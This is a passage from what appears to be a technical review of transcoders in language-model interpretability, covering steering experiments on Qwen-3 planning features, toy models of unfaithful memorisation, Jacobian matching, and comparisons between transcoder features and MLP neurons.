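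One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies a normalised squared error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, even with the best possible scaling. So the replacement gets the size of the effect about right, and most of the error is in its direction.

The agreement got much worse over later layers, with larger errors in the size of the effect than in its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. In the real model, the normalisation step divides by more when the residual stream vector is larger, which limits a growing perturbation. The replacement has no such limit. If they are right, some of the disagreement does not come from the transcoders. Larger transcoders did not help, and the largest were slightly less faithful,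 even though they had a lower error on ordinary text.

Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. One layer after the change, their normalised squared error was lower than that of cross-layer transcoders, but in the largest ones it built up slightly faster after several layers. The one-layer figures matter most for a single MLP layer, and they are moderately encouraging, but they may overstate the transcoder's accuracy. A change to the residual stream carries over into later layers in both models, whatever the MLP does, so if the comparison covers the whole residual stream, some of the similarity of 0.8 comes from this carry-over.

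### Planning features in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen ran the largest set of interventions with open per-layer transcoders. They tested whether Qwen-3 models choose a word in advance and whether that choice affects the words before it. Their simplest task uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The dataset has 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, of which 105 need "an".

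Among the model sizes with transcoders, only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably produced "an" when it was correct. The two smallest always produced "a". In the circuits for this task, the researchers often found features for the planned word, such as "accountant", at the position just before the article. They then automatically selected features that either raised the probability of the planned word or had that word in at least five of their ten strongest example texts.

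The interventions added Δ to the output of the real MLP layer, so the error term was recomputed. They set the planning features to zero where the model was right and multiplied them by five where it was wrong.

On sentences that needed "an", removing the features lowered the probability of the right article and boosting them raised it a lot, even in the 4B and 8B models, which often failed without the boost. On sentences that needed "a", neither change had much effect. This makes sense if the model defaults to "a" without these features. As a control, the researchers removed and boosted the same number of other active features, chosen at random. Removing these occasionally did harm, but boosting them never helped.

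The decoder vector of an "accountant" feature might happen to raise the probability of "an" directly, with no further computation. To test this, the boost was repeated with all the other features frozen. The effect was much weaker, and the boost now did harm as often as it helped, so most of the original effect must have gone through later features.

The results on other tasks were more mixed:

- **"Is" or "are":** the interventions worked on sentences that needed "is", the rarer answer, and had little effect on the others.
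- **"El" or "la" in Spanish:** the interventions had almost no effect, mainly because the researchers found few planning features. The models were also worse at this task.
- **Rhyming couplets:** they suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and inserted those for another. The 8B and 14B models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with around 60% for their normal rhyming. The words before the rhyme changed too, but they did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach.
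- **Steering stories towards a word:** they boosted features that promote one particular word while the model continued a children's story. In the best case, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, made sense and had adapted the preceding words to fit it.

The couplet experiment used strengths of −3 and 7 times the normal activation, which the researchers found by trial and error. This is a reasonable way to show that an effect is possible, but it gives little evidence of what the features do at their normal strength.

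The Spanish result shows a general problem with interpreting failed interventions. The models may not plan the word in Spanish, or they may plan it using something the transcoders left in the error term. Mao and colleagues, who used the same Qwen-3 transcoders to study how models manage stored memories, allow for this problem when reporting their own null results. When the 0.6B model had to extract a fact from a conversation, setting ten circuit features to zero had no more effect than zeroing random features in the same layers. They report no detectable contribution within the part of the model they traced, since the result cannot rule out a contribution from outside it.

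An experiment in Chinese suggests a way to detect what the transcoders miss. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, and the right one depends on the noun. The circuits contained features for planned nouns such as "bird", but often none for the specific measure word. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the planning features of one sentence and inserted those of another. The model then produced the expected measure word in up to 52.2% of cases, and freezing the other features roughly halved the effect. Something in the later layers must have carried the other half. The real MLP layers were running, so it could have been a computation that exists only in the error term. It could also have been a combination of weak, unlabelled features, and ten sentences are too few to tell which.

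### Why successful steering does not test the encoder

When Hanna and Ameisen multiply the activation of an "accountant" feature by five, they add the vector

4 z_i dec_i

to the output of the real MLP layer. The real model does everything after that. If "an" becomes more likely, the decoder vector is a causal handle: pushing the activations in this direction changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. This is useful to know, and it rules out features that are mere correlates with no effect.

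But the encoder vector affects the experiment only through the activation z_i, which sets the length of the added vector. Someone who found the same direction without a transcoder, for example by taking the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, could add the same vector and get the same result.

Suppose two transcoders each have a feature with the same decoder vector for "accountant", but one feature responds to descriptions of an accountant's work and the other to the word "financial". Both features have an activation of 2 on "Someone who handles financial records is", so every steering experiment on this text gives identical results. Their activations differ on "Someone who works in the financial district is", where at most one of the transcoders can match what the MLP layer does.

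The same caution applies to experiments that swap activations between prompts. Mao and colleagues copied the activations of ten features from one prompt into another in Qwen-3 8B. When both prompts came from the same stage of the memory task, this changed the most probable token in 110 of 200 cases, while copying other features from the same layers changed it in none. The new token was never the answer to the prompt that the activations came from. The features therefore had a causal effect but did not carry the answer, although the changed outputs alone might have suggested that they did.

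To test how a transcoder computes its output, a researcher has to change the layer's input and compare

TC(x + δ) − TC(x) with MLP(x + δ) − MLP(x)

For a small change δ in the input, the transcoder's output changes by approximately J_TC δ and the MLP's by J_MLP δ, so the test compares the two Jacobians along one direction. The result depends on the choice of δ, because a transcoder with few active features does not respond to most random directions and is most sensitive to the directions of its encoder vectors. Changing a word in the prompt and recording how the layer's input moves gives a more natural δ, but it may change many things at once. In the accountant example, replacing "financial records" with "company accounts" would distinguish the two transcoders, but a researcher would have to suspect the word "financial" before thinking of that test.

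## Evidence from models whose true computation is known

In a real language model, researchers have no correct answer to check a transcoder's features against. They can inspect the layer's weights, but its neurons are polysemantic, so the weights don't show which features a transcoder should find. Some researchers therefore train transcoders on layers they built themselves, whose mechanism they know. If the transcoder computes the output differently, they can see exactly where.

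### A layer that computes absolute values

Olah uses a layer that takes a vector and returns the absolute value of each entry:

y_i = |x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

This ReLU layer has two neurons for each entry of its input, one active when the entry is positive and one when it is negative. A faithful transcoder should have the same two features for each entry. In the training data, each entry is a random number between −1 and 1 with some fixed probability, and zero otherwise.

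On this data the transcoder learns almost exactly the right features. Olah uses a penalty that levels off as an activation grows, so it comes closer than the usual L1 penalty to counting active features. With L1, the transcoders learn duplicate features.

He then makes one input much more common than the rest:

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

The layer has no special treatment for p. It returns p unchanged, using three separate neurons. But when p makes up 5% of the training inputs, the transcoder learns an extra feature that adds

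p · ReLU(c (p · x) − b)

to the output. With c = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature is inactive unless the first three entries add up to more than 2, and at p it has an activation of 1 and outputs p. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. It would be faithful if the layer had memorised p, as language models probably do with some inputs. Here only the transcoder has memorised it.

Using the datapoint feature at p lowers the sparsity penalty, because it produces the correct output alone, while the general rule needs three active features to produce the same output. If p is 5% of the inputs, the average number of active features falls by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

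To get this saving, the transcoder has to keep the three general features inactive at p. Olah found that their encoder vectors had rotated to achieve this. As a made-up example, take the feature

ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃)

The general feature is zero at p, and it gives the right answer when x₁ is positive and the other two entries are zero. But memorising p has made it worse on other inputs. When x₂ is −0.5 and the other two entries are zero, its activation is 0.3, although the first output entry should be zero.

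Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product controls whether datapoint features form. This makes sense because the gain from memorising a repeated datapoint p is roughly the share of inputs equal to p, times the reduction in the number of active features, times the penalty on each. This gain has to outweigh the errors that the rotated features cause elsewhere.

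Olah measures memorisation using the vector that a feature adds to the output at p. The score is the vector's component along p minus the largest of its first three entries, and negative scores count as zero. A datapoint feature that adds (1, 1, 1) scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73. The general feature ReLU(x₁) adds (1, 0, 0), which gives about 0.58 − 1, so it scores zero. Olah calls the measure crude. It also requires knowing the correct features, so researchers couldn't apply it to a real layer.

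The toy model shows that a transcoder confined to one layer can learn the wrong mechanism. Olah designed it to produce this failure, so it doesn't show how often the failure happens in language models. He also presents the results as preliminary and asks readers to treat them with low confidence.

Real training data may meet the conditions. The repeated item has to be a vector entering the MLP layer, and repeated words often don't produce repeated vectors because attention mixes in their context. The clearest exception is the special token that opens a text. Nothing comes before it, so its vector is always the same. If every training window has 128 tokens and starts with this token, it makes up 0.8% of the inputs. Zhao and colleagues left these vectors out. Software licences and website boilerplate should also produce many near-repeats.

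These shares are probably well below 5%, but a real layer may need dozens of features where the toy model needs three, so memorising an input could replace more active features each time. Training a TopK transcoder also rewards memorisation. Its number of active features is fixed, but a datapoint feature would free the others to reduce the error on that token.

Olah distinguishes unfaithfulness from a failure of simplicity, in which a transcoder captures a real mechanism in a needlessly long way, as it might by approximating a continuous range of values with many separate features. He worries more about unfaithfulness, since a lack of simplicity only makes the layer harder to understand. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Lindsey and colleagues found features for single sums, such as 6 + 9, which could be unfaithful or just needlessly long, depending on how the model adds.

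### Matching Jacobians during training

The datapoint feature gives the right output at p but responds wrongly to changes in the input. If the third entry of the input falls from 1 to 0.9, the first three entries of the layer's output become (1, 1, 0.9). The feature with c = 1 and b = 2 has an activation of 0.9, so it outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

The Jacobians show the same mistake. For the first three entries at p, they are

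| Layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 |

The alignment between these tables is 1/√3, or about 0.58, which is the highest that one active feature can reach when the layer's Jacobian has three equal singular values. The mistake comes from using one feature where the layer uses three.

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty to the training loss:

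‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

In the example, the difference has six entries of −1, so the penalty at p is 6. No single feature could reduce it below 2, while the three general features reduce it to zero. The penalty therefore counteracts the advantage that favoured memorisation.

Computing this directly would be extremely expensive. For one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, each Jacobian has about 12.8 million entries, and there is a different one for every token. Olah avoids the full tables by using a random vector v. If the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then the average of vvᵀ is the identity matrix, and

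E‖(J_MLP − J_TC) v‖² = ‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

where E is the average over v. Training needs only the products J_MLP v and J_TC v, which are cheap to compute. But it does need the original layer's derivatives, and recordings of the layer's inputs and outputs don't contain them.

In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, but the general features for the three entries of p remained slightly rotated.

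A transcoder can also lower the new penalty without learning the right mechanism. For example, a feature with the activation ReLU(10x − 9.99) has a slope of 10 at x = 1, but its activation there is only 0.01, so it is barely penalised under L1. Features like this can adjust the Jacobian while contributing little to the output. Olah saw this in his experiments and found that the levelling-off penalty helped significantly, because it penalises small activations more heavily. He suggests penalising each feature's contribution to the Jacobian as well, but presents this only as an idea.

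*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes Jacobian matching as a proposed solution that forces the transcoder to learn a more similar procedure. This claim is stronger than Olah's evidence supports, because that evidence comes from a layer without superposition and a transcoder with enough features to copy it. Real transcoders have room to improve, as the comparison with neurons in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* showed. However, the rank limit prevents a transcoder with few active features from satisfying the Jacobian-matching penalty as the toy transcoder can.

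### A language model built from sparse layers

The absolute-value layer has nothing to do with language. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model whose MLP layers already have the form of a transcoder:

MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

The model has five layers and a residual stream with 256 dimensions. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active on any token. The model was trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4.

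Each MLP output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, and the neurons are unusually easy to interpret. One neuron in the middle layer is active on the word "lesson" when a character learns one at the end of a story. In a test on 100 neurons, a language model used written explanations to judge whether a neuron was active on a text, and was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from an ordinary model with the same loss.

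Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle MLP layer. Both had the true width, 8,192, and the true sparsity, eight active features. For each neuron in the layer, they found the feature whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the neuron's, then averaged these similarities over all neurons.

| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.010 | 0.038 |
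| Similarity to neurons' output vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Similarity to neurons' input vectors | 0.564 | not applicable |

The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower, and its match to the output vectors was 52.6% better. For comparison, 8,192 vectors with uniformly random directions would score about 0.24.

The absolute similarities are less impressive than the comparison. A cosine similarity of 0.709 means that the matching feature's direction accounts for about half of the neuron vector's squared length (0.709² ≈ 0.50). For the input vectors, 0.564 corresponds to about a third. A transcoder that copied V_in and V_out would have had no error and a similarity of 1, but training reduced the error to 1% while leaving the average similarity well below 1.

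Very different results could produce the same average, though. If the transcoder had recovered 60% of the neurons exactly and matched the rest at 0.27, little better than chance, the average would be about 0.71. This could happen if it missed mainly neurons that rarely activate, which hardly affect the error on text but count as much as common ones in the average. The transcoder would then describe the layer incompletely but mostly correctly. If instead nearly every neuron had a similarity of about 0.7, most features would be somewhat wrong.

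The input vectors match worse than the output vectors. This fits the earlier evidence that the loss does little to determine which directions features respond to. Decoder vectors, by contrast, appear directly in the output that the transcoder is trained to reproduce. The measure also matches input and output vectors separately, so the best matches for a neuron's input and output vectors may come from different features.

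#### How far the test favours transcoders

Korznikov and colleagues built the layer in the transcoder's form, which could favor the transcoder in the comparison. They note that the layer also suits SAEs, because its output is a sparse sum of fixed vectors, as an SAE assumes. They also repeated the test with transcoders that no longer had the layer's exact form. The transcoder did better than the SAE on every measure in every setting. For example, with four active features, the similarity to the output vectors was 0.661 for the transcoder and 0.378 for the SAE, and with BatchTopK it was 0.701 and 0.411.

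This makes it unlikely that the result depends on using TopK with exactly eight features, but it doesn't remove the transcoder's main advantage. An SAE's decoder could hold the correct output vectors, but its encoder has to work out from their sum which ones the layer used. With 8,192 vectors in 256 dimensions, many overlap, and one linear map followed by TopK may be unable to separate them. The transcoder receives the layer's input, and one linear map followed by TopK can identify the right neurons exactly from that input. So although Korznikov and colleagues describe the transcoder's task as harder, only the transcoder is sure to have a solution with zero error.

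The advantage also varies in size. With Matryoshka training, which makes smaller groups of features reconstruct the output by themselves, the transcoder's error was 0.036 and the SAE's 0.053, a ratio of about 1.5. In ordinary language models, some of the loss comparisons described earlier favored the transcoder and others favored the SAE. The ranking in the sparse model may therefore not hold for Llama or Gemma, whose MLP layers are gated and have many neurons active at once.

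The failure to recover the true vectors may generalize to real layers better than the ranking does. The transcoder had the right form, width and sparsity, and the layer had no dense activity to approximate. None of this is true for a real layer, so recovery could easily be worse there. But this is only a guess, since the evidence comes from one layer of one small model trained on very simple text, and a larger training set might make the wrong directions easier to rule out.

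Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, which made it closer to a real layer. Its normalised error was 0.078. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, and one dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns, including words for body parts and expressions of time. They used this layer to study how polysemantic neurons arise, but it would also make a good test for transcoders. Researchers could train a transcoder on the dense layer and check whether it recovers the neurons of the sparse original. That would be much closer to what people hope transcoders do in a language model, although the dense layer's own error would limit the precision of the result.

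### Steps that cross-layer transcoders skip

A cross-layer transcoder can go wrong in a way that involves several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a model built by hand to compute a Boolean expression:

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The model's first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer checks whether both are true. The cross-layer transcoder matched every output, but its second-layer features were never active. Its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly. Removing the second-layer neuron from the original model destroys the answer, so the original model does rely on the step that the transcoder skipped.

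The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Once a first-layer feature is active, having it also write to the second layer adds little or nothing to the penalty, while using a second-layer feature adds another activation.

A single-layer transcoder avoids this mistake because the second layer's input already contains the results of the first. When the researchers trained separate transcoders for each layer, the second one was active only when both XORs were true, like the original neuron.

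The way the cross-layer transcoder stored the answer does carry over to a single layer. Four of its features each responded to one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true. Like Olah's datapoint feature, they replaced a general rule with a list of cases, and in both models the sparsity penalty favoured the list. Such a list needs unusually few features in a small model with only 16 possible inputs, but a language model receives far too many inputs for a transcoder to store them all.

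The evidence from real language models is weaker, because nobody knows their true circuits. The researchers compared the two kinds of transcoder on Gemma 2 2B as it recited the MIT software licence. For the word "sell", the per-layer transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs working alongside features for the licence, while the cross-layer transcoder showed something like pure memorisation. Either account could be right. The transcoders also came from different groups, so differences in training may explain part of the disagreement.

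In an online discussion of the Boolean model, one reader argued that faithfulness should be judged by behaviour outside the training data. The reader suggested giving both models an input other than the two permitted values, and cared about a wrong mechanism only if it led to wrong predictions. One of the researchers replied that two different mechanisms can agree on every input, as two correct methods of multiplication do, so faithfulness must require more than matching outputs.

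Researchers can run the reader's test on a real layer without knowing the true mechanism. The test would reveal the flaw in Olah's datapoint feature, which gives the wrong response when the third entry of p drops to 0.9. But the result depends on which inputs they try. *how far can observation take us* calls an explanation observationally faithful over a domain if it gives the same output as the model for every input in that domain. A transcoder may pass on one domain and fail on a wider one.

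If a ReLU transcoder agreed with a single ReLU layer on every possible input, that would mostly settle whether it used the same mechanism too. The layer is linear except where a neuron switches on or off. The transcoder's slope would have to change at the same inputs, so apart from special cases, its features would respond to the same directions as the layer's neurons. Two different methods can give the same results, as with multiplication, only when there are several steps. But such a transcoder would reproduce the polysemantic neurons it was meant to replace. For its features to differ from the neurons, it has to disagree with the layer on some inputs, and the researcher has to decide which inputs matter.

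## Evidence from the layer's own neurons and weights

Transcoders trained on real language models copy many of the layer's neurons, although researchers train them largely to find an alternative to neurons. Researchers can compare each feature's encoder and decoder vectors with those of the neurons, and test whether the neurons would have explained the layer just as well. Neither check requires knowing the layer's true features.

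### Earlier results on neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether circuits made of neurons have to be large. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, for example by choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activations. Keeping about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons preserved almost all of its preference for the right verb. When they set only those 200 to their averages, the preference almost disappeared. Circuits of SAE features needed about as many units.

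Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse than SAEs because they used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector instead of the neurons' activations. Each entry is a weighted sum over all the neurons, so it has no particular role in the computation. Circuits made from the activations were about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap. However, the comparison covered a single grammatical skill and did not include transcoders.

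Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a standard set of SAE tests on transcoders, SAEs and the MLP's own neurons, and got similar scores for all three. One test measures how well a few units predict properties such as sentiment. On Gemma 2 2B, the transcoder scored 0.854, the SAE 0.846 and the neurons 0.827. But the neurons of a model with random weights scored 0.798, so the test is a poor measure of what a model has learned.

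They also found that most transcoder features did not resemble any neuron. They suggest that the transcoder may be creating new features instead of translating the layer's own. The unmatched features may instead correctly describe combinations of neurons. Deciding between these explanations requires finding out what those features do.

### Turning a gated neuron into two features

Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski investigate this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. The transcoders they test include the Qwen-3 transcoders, which Piotrowski helped release. They first had to put gated neurons and transcoder features in the same form, because a gated neuron has two input vectors and a feature has one.

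Write gate_i and up_i for the two input vectors of neuron i. Its activation is

a_i = σ(g_i) u_i, where g_i = gate_i · x and u_i = up_i · x

When a neuron is strongly active, g_i is usually large and positive. In that range σ(g_i) is close to g_i, so the activation is roughly the product g_i u_i. Its gradient, the direction in which a small change to x raises the activation fastest, is then

u_i gate_i + g_i up_i

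If u_i is about equal to g_i, this points along up_i + gate_i. If u_i is about equal to −g_i, it points along up_i − gate_i. The neuron therefore behaves like two features:

- When the activation is positive, the input direction is up_i + gate_i and the neuron adds its output vector.
- When the activation is negative, the input direction is up_i − gate_i and the neuron subtracts its output vector.

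Strong activations are about equally common with either sign. Each MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, so it has 20,480 of these half-neurons. The approximation doesn't cover weak activations, which Shabalin and Piotrowski mostly leave aside.

They then keep the k most active half-neurons on each token, with k equal to 32, 64 or 128, and set the rest to zero. The resulting sparse baseline has the form of a narrow transcoder, but its vectors come from the model's own MLP layer instead of from training a transcoder, and each half-neuron still computes the original gated product.

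### Lower KL divergence despite a larger error

Pruning alone works badly on Gemma 3 4B. The KL divergence is high, and the FVU is above 1, which means the pruned layer approximates the original layer's output less well than the mean of that output would. The likely cause is an extra normalisation step that Gemma 3 applies to the MLP layer's output.

Shabalin and Piotrowski correct for this with a trained matrix. If y is the output of the pruned layer, the corrected output is

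ŷ = W_recon y + b

Training starts with W_recon as the identity and reduces the FVU and the KL divergence together. The correction adds no active units, because y is a sum of neuron output vectors and multiplying it by W_recon only gives each neuron a new output vector. ŷ is still a sum of k terms and a bias.

With the correction, the pruned neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a substantially higher FVU. The KL advantage held on the other models they tried. They also tried adding a skip connection from the layer's input, which lowered the FVU further but did not improve the KL divergence. (The main text says that such additions close some of the FVU gap, while the appendix has the neurons overtaking transcoders on FVU too.)

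They conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The low KL divergence suggests that most of the neurons' error lies in directions that later layers hardly use. It is weaker evidence that neurons are better units than features, because the correction was trained partly on KL divergence, while most transcoders are trained only on squared error and those in the comparison had no correction. The transcoders might have done as well with a trained matrix applied to their own outputs.

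A comparison among transcoders avoids this problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained four versions for Gemma 3 4B, each with 32 active features, and report these figures for layer 22:

| Version | FVU | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting vectors | 0.195 | 1.29 |
| Encoders start at neuron directions | 0.209 | 1.16 |
| Each feature active only when its assigned neuron is | 0.221 | 1.15 |
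| Each feature trained to resemble a mix of four neurons | 0.213 | 1.38 |

Two of the three versions tied to neurons had a larger error (FVU) than the ordinary transcoder but changed the model's predictions less (lower KL divergence), so choosing among the four by FVU would not select the one with the lowest KL divergence. The third version was worse on both measures, so making features more like neurons does not always help.

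### Features that copy neurons

For each transcoder feature, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the half-neuron that matched it best. In most of the transcoders they examined, a distinct group of features closely resembled a half-neuron in both the encoder and the decoder vector. They call a feature a neuron feature if both vectors have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding vectors of the same neuron.

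They counted neuron features in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. These are some of the results for the second half of each model's layers, with a threshold of 0.7:

| Model | Share of all features | Share of active features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (lower L0) | 7.2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 55% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 3.8% | 14% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 9.4% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 34% |
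| Llama 3.2 1B (cross-layer) | 7.2% | 25% |

Neuron features make up more than half of the active features in seven of the 13 transcoders. They are a small part of most dictionaries but on average are active over ten times as often as other features. In most of the transcoders they are less common in the first half of the model, where they account for 22% of active features for Gemma 3 4B.

The shares depend heavily on the threshold and the layer. With a threshold of 0.6, neuron features make up 82.8% of active features in the layer two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B. That layer has only 43,008 half-neurons, but its transcoder has about 97,000 neuron features, so many half-neurons must have several copies. A transcoder's features can therefore contain a lot of repetition even when each one corresponds to something in the layer.

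A neuron feature usually isn't an exact copy of its neuron. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron ranked among the 32 most active neurons. If the feature leaves out some of the neuron's weaker activations, it may be easier to interpret, because neurons are polysemantic mainly at those activations. The evidence for this is a test in which a language model saw ten texts for each of two units and had to decide which unit an eleventh text came from. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the texts came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when the texts came from the whole range.

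Wider transcoders copy more of the layer's neurons, though the increase eventually stops. With 32,000 features, 78% of the neurons at layer 22 had a feature with a similar output vector. This share rose to 93% with 256,000 features and did not rise further with a million.

Even a network with the same form as the layer does not recover every neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a gated MLP to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. With the original number of neurons, it reached an FVU of 0.023 and matched 72.6% of them in both vectors. With an eighth as many, it matched only 0.9%, but its FVU was still only 0.152. A fairly small output error did not mean that training had found the original units, as was also the case for the transcoder that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a sparse layer.

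### The features that match no neuron

The active features that don't match a neuron could be real combinations of neurons or by-products of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at these features' Jacobians, their agreement between training runs and their distance from their random starting points.

#### Jacobian alignment

A transcoder's Jacobian has one term for each active feature, so researchers can compute its alignment with the MLP layer using only some of the features. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3. The neuron features alone had the same alignment, and the other features together had about 0.05. In all six Gemma Scope 2 transcoders the researchers tested, the neuron features accounted for nearly all the alignment in late layers.

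This also suggests that the other features contribute fairly little to the transcoder's Jacobian. If their contribution were as large as that of the neuron features and perpendicular to it, the whole Jacobian's alignment would be (0.3 + 0.05)/√2, or about 0.25.

Part of the contrast follows from the definition of a neuron feature. The layer's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron, so features chosen for their resemblance to neurons are bound to resemble some of those terms. The unmatched features' alignment of 0.05 is more informative. If these features correctly described concepts spread over several neurons, they should resemble the combined terms of those neurons, and such a low alignment would be hard to explain. Some of the disagreement may be harmless if Olah is right about the side effects of superposition.

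The test measures only first-order faithfulness, the response to very small changes in the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not compare how the features behave under larger interventions, and they measured alignment by feature group only in JumpReLU transcoders.

#### Agreement between training runs

They also trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as stable if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other run.

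| Width | Stable features | Of these, neuron features | Stable share of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Making the transcoder about 30 times wider only slightly more than doubled the number of stable features. At a width of one million, about 22,000 features were stable, which is close to the number of half-neurons in the layer (20,480). Only about half of these stable features were neuron features, though. More than 86% of the active features had no close match in the other run. Circuits built from transcoders from two separate training runs would therefore probably consist largely of different features.

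The result changes with JumpReLU, the activation function that Gemma Scope 2 uses. A JumpReLU transcoder with a width of about 262,000 had 67,000 stable features, only 13,000 of which were neuron features, so at least 54,000 features appeared in both runs without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these features, which are the best reason to doubt that neurons are the only real structure a transcoder finds. However, both runs could have learned the same spurious features.

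#### Distance from the random start

In two TopK transcoders with 262,000 features, the encoder vectors of neuron features ended up almost perpendicular to their random starting vectors. The encoder vectors of the other features stayed much closer to theirs, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. Many had a similarity above 0.8, so training had changed their direction relatively little.

Features that stay near different random starting points cannot end up alike, which explains much of the disagreement between runs. The last two of the three tests largely measure the same thing, although Shabalin and Piotrowski describe all three as independent.

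Longer training might also move the unmatched features further. Their TopK transcoders saw about 490 million tokens, while Paulo and colleagues trained on 8 billion. In the JumpReLU transcoder they checked, most features that were ever active had turned far from their starting vectors, whether or not they matched a neuron.

The unmatched features are also related to the layer's neurons. In a TopK transcoder with 32 active features, the neuron closest to an active feature was among the 128 most active neurons 64% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. This figure covers all features that were active often enough to measure, most of which match no neuron. A feature can thus depend on real activity in the layer even when its exact direction is partly determined by chance at the start of training.

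#### Starting at neuron directions

When the encoder vectors were instead initialized near neuron directions, features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron accounted for 95% of activation, up from 65%. This initialization also left fewer dead features. But about 69% of the features still did not qualify as neuron features in a test that required both the encoder and decoder vectors to have a similarity above 0.6.

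The number of neuron features therefore depends on the training method as well as the layer, and a low count may only mean that training started from a poor initialization. The count also depends on the cut-off, because the value that best separates neuron features from the rest varied from 0.6 to 0.9 between transcoders.

### Addition in Llama 3.1 8B

Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18 that write to a 16-dimensional part of the layer's output. The model normally answers 94.3% of the addition problems correctly, and setting these neurons to zero lowers its accuracy to 23.6%.

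Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that write to the same 16 dimensions. In the widest open transcoder they tried, with 131,072 features, they found 87. Subtracting the contributions of all 87 from the MLP layer's output lowered accuracy to 30.6%. The features responded to the same repeating patterns in the numbers as the neurons did, such as those that recur every ten.

Of the 87 features, 63 each had a decoder vector that closely matched one of the neurons. Removing only these left accuracy at 75.2%, while reversing their contributions lowered it to 43.7%. The other 24 had no noticeable effect when removed alone, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training.

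However, removing the 24 features along with the 63 lowered accuracy by a further 45 percentage points, which would be odd if the 24 were artefacts. The model may need only one of the two groups, in which case removing one at a time would hide its importance. The closely matched features clearly matter for addition, but the fall to 30.6% can't be attributed to them alone.

The search used the output dimensions already identified from the neurons, so it would also have missed any addition features that write to other dimensions. Removing the features, like the steering experiments, hardly tests their encoders.

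### Where transcoders do better

Shabalin and Piotrowski used 113 tests of whether a single unit can detect something like toxic text or a programming language. Neurons matched or beat transcoders on every model tested. Transcoders did consistently better only at detecting specific pairs of words.

They therefore collected 1,500 common phrases, such as "social security" and "public health", and looked in the first six layers for the unit that best detected each one. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a unit is more active on a text with the phrase than on one without it. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best transcoder features had an average AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.891 for the best neurons.

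The difference was larger for the text that activated each chosen unit most, which contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. A neuron may help distinguish "social security" from the test's other examples while responding most strongly to something else.

This advantage depends on how the transcoder is trained. For Qwen-3 4B, the rate was 21.7% with Matryoshka training but 2.6% for a plain TopK transcoder, although both detected the phrases about equally well by AUC. A feature for a phrase also doesn't prove that the model treats the phrase as a unit. With eight neurons instead of one, the average AUC in the first layer of Gemma 3 4B rose to 0.991, so the information is present in small groups of neurons, but the model may never combine it the way the feature does.

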